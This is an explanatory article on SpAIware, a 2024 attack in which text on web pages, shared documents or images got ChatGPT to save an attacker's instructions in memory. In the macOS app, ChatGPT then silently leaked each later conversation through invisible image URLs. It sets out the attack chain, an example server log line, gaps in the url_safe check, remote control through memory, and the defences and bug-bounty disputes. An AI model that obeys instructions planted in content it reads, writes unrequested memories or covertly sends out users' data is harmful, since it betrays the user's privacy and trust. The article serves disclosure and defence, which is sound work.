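# SpAIware: persistent prompt injection through ChatGPT's memory

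## How ChatGPT's memory works and how an image can leak a chat

SpAIware is an attack on ChatGPT that the security researcher Johann Rehberger made public in September 2024. Text on a web page or in a document could get ChatGPT to save an attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. In the macOS app, those instructions then made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own answers to the attacker's server, in that conversation and in later ones. The attack drew attention because it continued across conversations. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) treated it as lasting spyware inside an AI tool, Schneier relayed it on his security blog in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) still works through it as a reference case. Rehberger writes the blog Embrace The Red. He built red teams,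 which attack their own employer's systems to find weak points, at Microsoft and Uber and then directed one at Electronic Arts, according to his *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association.

He built the attack from known parts: a weakness of language models called indirect prompt injection, a memory that ChatGPT can write to without the user's approval, and a way to send text out of a chat in an image's URL.

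### Indirect prompt injection

A language model continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. When someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page, the software joins OpenAI's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into a single stream for the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper from Microsoft, that the model cannot distinguish which parts of the stream came from which source. A sentence on the page phrased as a command may therefore work just as if the user had typed it. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI reads for its user, so that the AI follows them.

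The early demonstrations were mostly jokes. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* mentions one in which a user asked ChatGPT about a YouTube video. Whoever wrote the video's transcript had included an instruction for the AI. When ChatGPT read the transcript, it followed the instruction and "Rickrolled" the user, serving up the Rick Astley song used in the old internet prank.

The weakness has been public since 2022. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) credits the company Preamble with reporting it to OpenAI in May 2022, the programmer Simon Willison with naming it "prompt injection", and Kai Greshake and colleagues with describing the indirect form. Nobody has fixed it, and a comparison with SQL injection helps explain why. In that older flaw, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed it by sending user input to the database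 separately from the commands, so that the input is never run as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that because a model only predicts the next token, prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that designers should instead limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

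Marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily is a partial defence. In experiments with GPT models, Hines and colleagues found that this cut the share of successful attacks from more than half to under 2%, but an attacker can usually reword a failed attempt and try again.

Users seem to run into such text by chance only rarely. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. Around 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. In 5,200 test runs with 13 models, the smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and less often when the page kept its structure. These figures describe the web at large, so they are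 of little use for estimating the risk in SpAIware, where an attacker has persuaded the user to open a particular page.

### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a feature on 13 February 2024 that lets ChatGPT remember information between conversations, initially as a test with a small portion of users. All subscribers to the paid Plus plan outside Europe and Korea got it on 29 April, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and free users followed in September.

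ChatGPT saves memories through a tool named "bio", a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a message in a set form. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, a weblog note published the day after the announcement, found the new tool by having ChatGPT print its system prompt, the text that OpenAI places ahead of every conversation. The tool's description instructed the model to address a message to bio and write down any information to be remembered, and added that this information would appear in the context of future conversations.

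When a user types "Please remember that I like cookies", Rehberger's test sentence, the model writes a short note to the memory tool. The software stores the note and shows the words "Memory updated" with the answer; clicking them opens the note. Whenever the user starts a new chat, the software adds all the stored notes to the end of the system prompt. This makes the model's starting text slightly longer without changing the model itself the way training would.

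ChatGPT also saves details without being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and when the parent later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT produces a jellyfish in a party hat. In another, a user explains that meeting notes should have headlines, bullets and a list of action items at the bottom, and ChatGPT writes them that way from then on. The saved preference is effectively a standing instruction, and memory can hold other instructions too. Once a memory is in the context, the model can't judge where it came from any better than it can with a web page. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes this in its formal model of SpAIware. In that model, each new session starts with an empty context and then loads the memory, which counts as reading untrusted content.

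OpenAI gave users some ways to notice a bad memory, but, as Rehberger points out in his paper, it decided against asking them to confirm a memory before ChatGPT saves it. The "Memory updated" notice, which appears only after the save, was added after the February version. In April, the technology site Thurrott (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "now lets you know when memories are updated", because of feedback from the test. Memory was also on by default, as Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* noted in May, so ChatGPT could save memories for people who had never chosen to use the feature.

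Deleting a chat leaves its memories in place because OpenAI stores them separately from the transcript, with no link between the two. ChatGPT still loads them into the next chat. To remove a memory, the user has to delete it in the settings or tell ChatGPT to forget it. (OpenAI's help pages carried much the same warning in 2026, by which time memory also drew on past chats, files and connected apps.) Someone who grew suspicious of a conversation and deleted it would therefore have removed the evidence while leaving the instruction in memory. Users could keep saved memories out of a conversation by switching memory off or by using "temporary chat", a mode that neither reads the memory nor adds to it.

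### The image leak

ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses typed symbols for headings, links and images. An image in Markdown is a reference made up of a web address and an optional caption. The client, meaning the web page or app where the person uses ChatGPT, fetches the file from whichever server the address names and displays it without the user clicking anything.

A web address can include extra text after a question mark, which the server receives as part of the request. Ordinary sites use this text for things like search terms. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that sites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so anyone who can get a model to load an address containing private data can read that data in the log. In ChatGPT's case, the model writes the address itself and can draw on the whole conversation.

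Here is an invented case. A user writes: "My biopsy is on Tuesday". Somewhere earlier in the context there is an attacker's instruction to end each answer with an image whose address contains the user's latest message. ChatGPT replies with some sensible advice about preparing for the appointment, and below it places a reference to a file, dot.png, on the attacker's server, with the user's sentence attached. Since addresses cannot contain spaces, each space becomes the code %20. The client asks the server for dot.png, and the server adds a line to its log:

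```
2024-06-14 09:12:44   GET /dot.png?q=My%20biopsy%20is%20on%20Tuesday   200
```

GET marks a request for a file, 200 means that the server delivered it, and the rest is the message. If dot.png is a single transparent pixel, the user sees only the advice. The attacker needs no special software on the server, because web servers normally keep such logs. As long as the instruction stays in the context, each new message adds another line to the log.

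Two people found this leak in the spring of 2023. Roman Samoilenko found it first, at the end of March. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes his version, which used a one-pixel image and a website that tampered with the visitor's clipboard. Anyone who copied text from the site also copied hidden instructions, which they then pasted into ChatGPT themselves. Rehberger found the leak independently in early April and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he showed that the clipboard trick would soon be unnecessary because plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch web pages or video transcripts, could bring in the hostile text. The text leaked in his demonstration included a mock secret from earlier in the chat, so the attacker could get what the user had typed before the hostile page arrived.

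OpenAI replied that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no change. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* gives the formal decision as "won't fix". OpenAI's view has some merit if one considers the image alone, since the function was meant to show pictures. Rehberger's case rested on the combination of an app that loads any address, a model that writes the address, and a stranger who can instruct the model. Microsoft, which had received the same report about Bing Chat a day earlier, agreed with him. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* lists the issue as fixed on 15 June 2023, through a setting that generally stops the browser from loading images from outside sites. Rehberger's 2024 paper names eleven products in which he found and reported the flaw, including Anthropic's Claude, Google Bard and GitHub Copilot Chat.

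While OpenAI left the leak open, it became easier to exploit. In the summer of 2023 OpenAI introduced Custom Instructions, a settings field for preferences that apply to all future chats. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that text in this field could make ChatGPT leak data at every turn of every conversation. This was already persistence, meaning that an attacker's instructions outlast the chat in which they arrived. But users filled in this field themselves, whereas the model wrote the memories introduced in 2024. On 12 December 2023 Rehberger published "The Thief", a custom version of ChatGPT that, as SecurityWeek reported, tried to persuade users to reveal their email address and password and sent them to an outside server. OpenAI began to act within days of its publication.

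### url_safe, a check inside each client

Rehberger noticed the change when a theft he had demonstrated live on a consenting victim ran into a new obstacle the next day. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes what he found. Before the web version of ChatGPT displays an image, it now sends the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which returns "true" (safe) or "false" (not safe). If the result is "false", the client does not load the image.

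The client has to check the address before fetching the image, because the fetch itself leaks the data. In the biopsy example, the client would first send the address of dot.png, with the sentence attached, to OpenAI, which already has the conversation. OpenAI would answer "false", so the client would not fetch the image and nothing would appear in the attacker's log.

OpenAI did not publish the rule its check used to decide which images were safe to load. Rehberger saw that some images from unfamiliar sites still got through, and he found that they could leak small amounts of text. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix "half-baked" and thought it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside domains. For SpAIware, though, the quality of the check mattered less than which apps requested it.

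OpenAI's servers decided whether an image could be loaded, but the client had to request that decision from url_safe. ChatGPT's answer leaves the server as text, including any image reference, and the text is the same for a browser, an iPhone or a Mac. Each client has its own code for turning the reference into a picture. OpenAI added the url_safe request to the web client's code, but the iOS app of December 2023 lacked it. A client without the request loads the image as before, with no error or warning.

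Rehberger guessed that OpenAI chose the design for speed, since ChatGPT streams its answers to the screen as the model writes them. He suggested checking on the server instead and warned that OpenAI would otherwise have to repeat the fix for each app.

OpenAI then released the macOS app in 2024 without the check. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the Android app as another new client with the same vulnerability. But according to OpenAI's release notes, the Android app came out on 25 July 2023, five months before url_safe existed, and Rehberger had suspected in December that it was exposed. It seems more likely that the Android app was an old client OpenAI had not fixed. The same person could have the check in a browser and lack it in an app, even with the same account. Saved memories belong to the account, so a note that ChatGPT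 saved during a browser chat would also be in the context when that person next opened the app on a Mac.

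## What Rehberger demonstrated between May and September 2024

In May 2024 Rehberger published the first part of SpAIware, showing that a stranger's text could make ChatGPT save a memory. In July he used a planted memory to stop ChatGPT from answering questions. In September he published the version that copied conversations to an outside server, having reported it to OpenAI in June.

### May: three ways into the memory

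Rehberger's May post on Embrace The Red describes three ways he tried to get outside text into a chat: a linked Google document, an uploaded image, and a web page that ChatGPT opened with its browsing tool. Each time, he wanted ChatGPT to save things about the user that the user had never said.

Rehberger tested injection through a document using Connected Apps, a feature that lets users bring files from Google Drive or OneDrive into a conversation. In the simple version of the test, the document contained only the injection, which included a list of invented facts. When he referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT saved each fact as a separate memory, then drew on those memories in a new conversation.

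His video shows a version that is harder to spot. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, he put the text in the document's header, in a tiny font the same colour as the background. The catalogue also notes that the text stays in the document. Anyone who shares the file and asks ChatGPT about it can end up with the same false memories, and it is hard to trace where they came from. The date ChatGPT displayed with each memory was little help, because Rehberger found that it was not the date on which the memory had been saved.

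The first route Rehberger got working was an uploaded image. When he asked ChatGPT to analyse it, ChatGPT followed the instructions in the image and wrote memories.

Rehberger had more trouble with browsing. ChatGPT fetched his test page but did not call the memory tool, although attacks through similar pages had worked easily in the past. He first suspected a security control in software that disables tools once a chat contains untrusted content, however the attacker words the page. But some rewordings worked, so he concluded that the obstacle was probably only a language model's judgement about the text. One rewording worked "at least 2-3 times". Another, which needed several turns of conversation, worked a few times but was "flaky". He did not say how many attempts had failed.

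The browsing route soon became much more reliable. In a follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger wrote that his pages for adding and deleting memories now worked "close to 100%" of the time. The page for adding memories could still fail if the account already had some, so he wrote another that worked better in that case. He put these pages online for readers to try. He describes changing only his own wording, so the earlier failures were probably due more to his first attempts than to ChatGPT's resistance.

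Rehberger created dozens of false memories with a single injection, and he could also delete all of the user's saved memories. Another page in the follow-up had ChatGPT draw a picture based on the user's memories, which showed that a hostile page could use stored memories as well as change them.

He also warned that ChatGPT sometimes called its tools at random, so one odd memory is poor evidence of an attack. But random tool calls do not explain the document test, where the saved memories matched the hostile list item by item.

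### July: a memory that stops ChatGPT answering

Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* demonstrates a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unusable. A web page or document plants a single memory that makes ChatGPT answer every message, even in new chats, with a notice that it is down for maintenance. This continues until the user deletes that memory or turns off ChatGPT's memory feature.

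This attack sends no data out of the account. It needs no image, so the url_safe check does not affect it, and it should work in any client that loads the memory, though Rehberger does not say which ones he tried. The victim sees the effect at once, but may well believe the notice and wait for OpenAI to fix the problem.

The July test is also the simplest illustration of how an instruction in memory about how to answer can apply to every reply, which SpAIware relies on, while a false fact matters only when the conversation turns to that subject.

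### September: the full chain

By the time Rehberger described SpAIware in public, OpenAI had fixed the leak in the macOS app. The September post on Embrace The Red goes through the attack as it worked before the fix:

1. The user has ChatGPT open a web page, or analyse a document, that an attacker has prepared.
2. The text on the page gets ChatGPT to call the memory tool and save a note. The note is an instruction to add an image to each answer, with the conversation's text in the image's address.
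3. The user carries on with that chat or starts another. In a new chat, the software loads the note along with the user's other memories.
4. ChatGPT answers the question and adds the image. The macOS app fetches it from the attacker's server without first asking url_safe.
5. The server receives the user's message and ChatGPT's reply as part of the request. The next message sets off steps 4 and 5 again.

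The earlier of the two videos shows the image in the chat, which makes the leak easier to follow, while the later one uses an invisible image. In commentary quoted by TechSpot, Rehberger says of the second chat, "When you start a new conversation, it actually is still exfiltrating the data."

The attack chain uses two hostile texts. The text on the web page has to work only once, to get the note saved, while the note has to work at every turn. Some time in July, the text on Rehberger's page stopped working, and he replaced it with one that worked, which he used in the later video. He does not say what had changed. The failure presumably only prevented new notes from being planted. An account that already had the note would not have needed the web page again, so it would have kept leaking data, although Rehberger does not report testing this.

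### What persistence added

In the image leaks of 2023, an instruction from a web page normally lasted only as long as the conversation that contained it. If someone opened a hostile page while planning a holiday, the attacker could read that chat but not a new one about a medical result. With SpAIware, the attacker could also read the medical chat and every later chat in the macOS app, until someone deleted the planted memory or closed the leak.

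Hostile text can also persist in other ways. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a survey of 36 attacks and studies, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by how the text gets back into the model's context. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the text sits in an email, a document or a calendar invitation and returns only when the application fetches that item again. A hostile email about an invoice might do nothing for months, until the user asks the assistant about invoices. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text sits in a memory that the application loads every time, so the instruction is present whatever the user asks about. The survey puts SpAIware in this second class.

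They write that this form "guarantees" that the hostile text becomes active again. The text is indeed loaded each time, as long as memory is on and the user is not in a temporary chat. It's less certain that ChatGPT then follows it, since a model can fail to follow an instruction or carry it out badly. Rehberger gives no figure for how often ChatGPT left the image out or put only part of the text in the address. But the attacker could tolerate many such failures, because if ChatGPT followed the note in only half its answers, the server would still receive something from most longer conversations.

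The Google document from May combines both forms. ChatGPT loads the false memories in every chat, and the hostile text stays in the shared file. If a user cleared ChatGPT's memory and later asked about the same file, ChatGPT could have saved the false memories again. Rehberger doesn't describe testing this, but nothing in his account would have prevented it.

Brodt and colleagues say SpAIware reached four of their seven attack stages: it gained access, overrode ChatGPT's instructions, persisted and stole data. It did not spread from one user to another.

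### The same account in a browser and on a Mac

SpAIware depended on the ChatGPT client as well as the account. TechSpot reported that the attack did not work on the website and that Rehberger had tested it only on the macOS app. The whole attack chain would probably have worked on phones too, because the older image leak also existed there, but he did not demonstrate this.

Rehberger does not discuss a person who uses ChatGPT in a browser at work and in the Mac app at home, but the outcome can be inferred from how the parts work. If the hostile note were already in that person's account, ChatGPT would follow it in both places and write the reference to the attacker's image. At work, url_safe would reject the address, so the browser would fetch nothing. At home, the app would fetch the image, and the attacker would receive the conversation.

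The daytime chats may not have been safe either. ChatGPT keeps past conversations in the account, and their text would still contain the blocked image references. If the user later opened one of those chats on the Mac, the app would fetch the images, provided it displayed old answers the same way as new ones. This follows from putting the check in the client, though nobody appears to have demonstrated it.

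Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, published in June, showed that ChatGPT's browsing tool could also leak personal details through the web addresses it opened, despite OpenAI's restrictions on those addresses. In his attack, the user pastes in a long piece of code that contains hidden instructions. One demonstration revealed the user's age bracket, and another revealed a postal code. The method sent about ten characters per prompt, slowly enough that a user might notice and stop it. Rehberger's September post cites this paper as evidence that url_safe still let some information out.

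Schwartzman suggested that an attacker could use memory here too, by planting a request for ChatGPT to save the user's age whenever it came up and collecting the answer with a second injection a month later. That would make even a narrow leak more useful, because the attacker would not have to steal the age during the conversation in which the user mentioned it. But this attack needs two successful injections to get one fact, whereas SpAIware on a Mac needed one injection and sent whole messages.

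### How strong this evidence is

Rehberger's videos show the whole SpAIware attack, from the web page to the text arriving on his server, and one successful run is enough to prove that an attack is possible. Some outside evidence also supports his demonstration. OpenAI changed the macOS app in response, readers could try the public test pages for the memory step themselves, and Schwartzman had independently found that ChatGPT could leak personal data on a stranger's instructions.

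The demonstrations provide very little evidence of how often the attack would succeed. "Close to 100%" is an impression given without a number of attempts, and it refers to adding and deleting memories from a web page. There is no rate for the complete chain. Any rate would also have gone out of date quickly, as the July failure shows. The same text on the same page worked in June and had stopped working by August.

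Researchers who measure how often prompt injection succeeds have tended not to measure how often it leaks data. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) compared styles of injection and found one about 24 times as successful as another. For data theft from ChatGPT, however, it presents a proof of concept like Rehberger's, in which an invented victim's birthday appears in the attacker's server log. The criteria for this part are whether the attack can be reproduced, whether people could realistically encounter it, and whether specific private information gets out. These are reasonable tests of whether a danger is real, but they can't show how likely a typical user is to be affected.

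The demonstrations don't show whether anyone used SpAIware against real people, and Rehberger describes no victims. MITRE ATLAS labels his May attack with the Google document an "Exercise". It uses "Incident" for cases such as a fake email tool that secretly copied its users' mail to a criminal. MITRE dates the exercise to February 2024, but by his own timeline, Rehberger reported the problem of false memories to OpenAI in May. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the attack was designed so that victims would not notice it. OpenAI stores the memories, so it could look for victims much more easily than any outside researcher could.

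The number of people exposed is also uncertain. Free users got memory only at the start of September, as The Hacker News reported, and the fix for the macOS app came about a week before Rehberger published on September 20. For most free users, the memory feature and the vulnerable app therefore overlapped only briefly. For many Plus subscribers, who had had memory since the spring, the overlap lasted at least from June, when Rehberger reported the working chain, until September.

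### What the user had to do, and what they could see

The attack required the user to have memory switched on, which was the default, to get ChatGPT to read the attacker's page or document, and then to keep using the macOS app. The user did not have to click on a link, install anything or approve the new memory. The attacker did not need the user's password or any access to their computer.

Phishing attacks routinely get people to open a particular page, and asking ChatGPT to summarise a page may feel safer than reading it. An attacker could also put the malicious text in a document that people already had reason to open, as the May test with a shared file suggests.

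Users had the best chance of noticing the attack when ChatGPT saved the planted memory. ChatGPT displayed its "Memory updated" notice in the May and July demonstrations, and probably in the SpAIware attack as well, since Rehberger mentions no way of suppressing it. But the same notice appeared after every harmless save, so a user who had seen it many times had little reason to click it.

ChatGPT showed no notice in later chats because it was only reading the memory, not adding to it. The answers looked normal and the image was invisible. The note remained in the list of memories in the settings, though by then possibly among dozens of others.

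## OpenAI's response, the fix and what it left open

OpenAI fixed the leak in the macOS app about three months after Rehberger reported the complete attack. It had closed his earlier report, which covered only memory, without treating it as a security problem. After the fix, a stranger could still use text to write to ChatGPT's memory.

### The reports and their dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Rehberger reports that untrusted content can make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closes the report as a "Model Safety Issue". |
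| June 2024 | Rehberger reports the full chain, with a video of ChatGPT leaking one chat after another. |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, which stops the leak. |
| 20 September 2024 | Rehberger presents the attack at BSides Vancouver Island, a security conference. |
| Early October 2024 | Rehberger reports more gaps in url_safe and a way to control ChatGPT remotely through its memory. |

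This account comes mainly from Rehberger's posts on Embrace The Red, and OpenAI does not appear to have published its own. In a press statement quoted by Fox News, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" and said it deals with new techniques in the application or "at the model layer via instruction hierarchy", which means training a model to rank instructions from OpenAI and the user above commands in a web page. OpenAI did not explain in the statement why it had closed the May report.

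### A safety issue or a security flaw?

The most likely explanation is in the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules as they stood at the launch in April 2023. OpenAI excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses "unless they have an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covered. It argued that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them on a separate form.

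Rehberger disputes that label because saved memories are data in a user's account, and someone with no rights to the account can add memories or delete them all by writing a web page. In computer security, integrity means that only people with permission can change data. The attack breaks integrity, so the flaw that allows it is a security vulnerability. In his May post on Embrace The Red, he wrote that it "has nothing to do with 'model safety'".

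OpenAI never published its reasoning, so this is a reconstruction of the best case for its side. OpenAI would accept that memories are the user's data but deny that a stranger changed them. ChatGPT wrote the memory with a tool it was allowed to use, after reading a page the user had given it. The attacker did not bypass a password or an access rule. The model does not reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't, and an engineer can't fix that with a line of code. If OpenAI paid a bounty for every page that exploited this weakness, it would keep paying for the same unsolved research problem.

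The part about research is right, since nobody has yet built a model that reliably ignores hostile text. But the attack bypassed no access rule only because OpenAI hadn't put one between the web page and the memory tool. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its own legitimate authority for them. Schwartzman described his own attack on ChatGPT in these terms. A confused deputy is a security flaw even though the program stays within its permissions. OpenAI could have protected the memory without a model that nobody can fool, by making an ordinary code change so that the software asked the user before saving.

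OpenAI's exception for a verifiable security impact also supports Rehberger's case. ChatGPT was a covered service, and anyone can check the list of memories for a false entry. The July memory stopped ChatGPT from answering at all, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss it as harmless, as it might a false note about liking cookies.

Rehberger's argument is too broad. Any page that misleads ChatGPT changes stored data in a sense, because the wrong answer is saved in the chat history, but few people would call every such answer a security breach. A planted memory is different because the user didn't ask for it and it affects conversations unrelated to the page. He has the stronger case if his argument is limited to these differences.

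The label mattered in practice because a researcher whom OpenAI turned away had few other places to report a flaw. When Schwartzman reported his leak in 2024, OpenAI judged it "non applicable". He then tried MITRE, which assigns CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities, but it said it could not issue one for a web application that customers do not control. A Japanese agency, the IPA, also declined, because OpenAI's terms of use made users responsible for their input and the output they received.

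OpenAI (2026) changed this in part on 25 March, when it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts prompt injection by third parties if the attacker's text makes an agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. Rehberger's first browsing tests would probably have fallen short of that rate, but his later pages, at "close to 100%", would have met it. It isn't clear that OpenAI would count a false memory as harmful. The threshold is also high for an attack whose effects last. A page that succeeds with one in ten of its 10,000 readers would fall below it but still leave 1,000 people with a planted memory.

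### What the September fix changed

The fix stopped the image leak. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, a later post, describes it as covering both iOS and macOS, where the apps had lacked url_safe until then. Rehberger said plainly that OpenAI had not fixed the planting of memories. A website or document could still get ChatGPT to store whatever its author wanted, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes another way to do this.

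Updating the app did not remove the hostile note from an account that already held it. The note would have stayed until the user deleted it, and an attacker who found another way to leak data could have used it. Anyone who put off the update kept the vulnerable code, so Rehberger urged readers to check their version.

Several press accounts misdescribed the fix. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* presents url_safe as a response to SpAIware, but OpenAI had added it to the website nine months earlier, in December 2023. BGR's *ChatGPT memory exploit left your private chat data exposed* (2024) said that the attack could not affect memory on the website, but the website blocked only the image. Fox News wrote that the new version "encrypts conversations". Encryption would not have helped, because the app itself was sending the text to the attacker. The Hacker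 News correctly reported that OpenAI had closed the exfiltration route.

### Gaps in url_safe, and remote control

The September fix gave the apps the same protection as the website, but that protection had gaps. In December 2023 Embrace The Red reported a test with 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed url_safe, and Rehberger sent the word "hi" to his server, one letter per request. He could not work out why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" did not.

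Leaking text this way is slow, but an attacker doesn't always need whole sentences. If each of nine permitted addresses stands for an age bracket, a single request reveals roughly how old the user is. Schwartzman's attack on the browsing tool also conveyed information through the choice between permitted addresses, and he wrote that his techniques would work with images too. He expected "a cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT opened addresses supplied by strangers.

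Rehberger found much larger gaps in 2024. The check accepted some well-known sites where anyone can open an account, and some of these let account holders read a log of incoming requests. An attacker with such an account could again receive whole messages. Adding the check to the apps did not close this gap, because it was in url_safe itself.

Rehberger combined these gaps with memory in a demonstration he reported to OpenAI in early October. The SpAIware memory had contained a single task, fixed when he planted it. The new memory contained an instruction to visit a page he controlled whenever the user started a new conversation, and to do whatever he had written there. He could therefore give ChatGPT new instructions long after the user had opened the hostile page. In the demonstration, he had ChatGPT change the user's name in memory, draw a picture based on planted false memories that the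 user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix, and then send information out.

Rehberger described this as the foundation of a new kind of botnet, a network of machines that take orders from an attacker. His evidence doesn't establish that, because he gives no success rate and doesn't show control of a large number of accounts. Still, the demonstration makes the open memory tool look more serious, because an attacker could plant a note when no leak was available and use it once one appeared.

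OpenAI was slow to close these gaps. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* showed that some of the gaps Rehberger had reported ten months earlier could still be exploited. He had asked about them several times over the previous month and received no update. The risk had also grown, because ChatGPT now loaded information about past chats into new ones. A hostile document could therefore expose earlier conversations as well, whereas SpAIware could steal only what the user said after the attack.

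OpenAI strengthened the check at about that time and explained the new rule in January 2026. OpenAI says ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the company's web crawler, which has no access to anyone's chats, has already found that exact address in public. An address that ChatGPT has just built from a user's message will normally fail because it has never existed before. ChatGPT then looks for another site or shows the user a warning. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls this a significant improvement, although a choice between addresses that are already public can still reveal a little information. Rehberger also worried that an OpenAI developer might not know about the check and release a product without it, as had already happened with the Mac app.

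### Should ChatGPT ask before saving?

Better checks on addresses don't protect the memory itself. Rehberger proposed changes to protect it in May 2024 and repeated the main ones in October. He wanted ChatGPT to ask the user before saving a memory or deleting all memories, to stop using tools automatically once a chat contained untrusted content, and to limit how many memories it could add at once.

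A limit on bulk saving would have weakened his May test, which planted dozens of false memories, but it would not have stopped SpAIware, which needed only one saved memory.

If ChatGPT had asked before every save, the user would have seen that note before it could do any harm. An instruction to attach the conversation to an image address looks odd even to someone who knows nothing about security, though a false fact might well get through. But asking would interrupt people. Automatic memory is convenient because nobody has to manage it, and the parent whose toddler loves jellyfish doesn't want to approve a note about it. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported on a study of 2,050 memory entries, most of which ChatGPT had initiated itself, so the questions would come often. OpenAI has made a similar point about links,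 saying that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

The proposal about untrusted content avoids most of this. ChatGPT could save the detail about the jellyfish in an ordinary chat without asking, and ask only in chats where it had read a web page, a document or an image. The software can detect when it has fetched something, so the rule doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. It would annoy someone who looks up recipes and then mentions being vegetarian, and it would miss hostile text that users paste in themselves, as in Schwartzman's attack. It's still probably the best of Rehberger's ideas, because it wouldn't interrupt most everyday use and would have covered all three of the routes he tested in May.

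OpenAI has since moved closer to his view of the underlying problem. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about OpenAI's web browser, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the browser's agent, and one email the model devised got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) concludes that a system should limit the damage when manipulation succeeds, and that potentially dangerous actions should not happen silently. OpenAI was writing mostly about sending data and opening links, but saving a stranger's standing instruction to memory seems dangerous enough to fall under the same principle.

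OpenAI has been stricter than Rehberger asked at least once. It launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites for the user, with memory switched off, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. VentureBeat reports that it did so because its red team had demonstrated attacks that leaked data little by little. In 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting to restrict the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. A flaw in the setting let chats leak anyway until OpenAI patched it on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

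### ChatGPT's memory since 2025

The argument about asking before saving depends on ChatGPT saving one note at a time. OpenAI began moving away from that design in April 2025, when it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Willison noticed the change when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", where he lives, because he had mentioned the town in other conversations.

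Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, preferred the old notes, which he said "kept me in control" because he could read each one and delete those he didn't want. He objected that ChatGPT now maintained a detailed summary of his conversations and loaded it into every new chat. He was concerned about the quality of answers rather than attacks, but users need the same control to find a planted instruction. He asked for memory that stays within a single project, and OpenAI released that in August 2025.

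In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a more capable version of what it calls "dreaming", a background process that goes through many conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company did this because saved memories depended on strong cues such as "remember that" and went out of date. With dreaming, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went.

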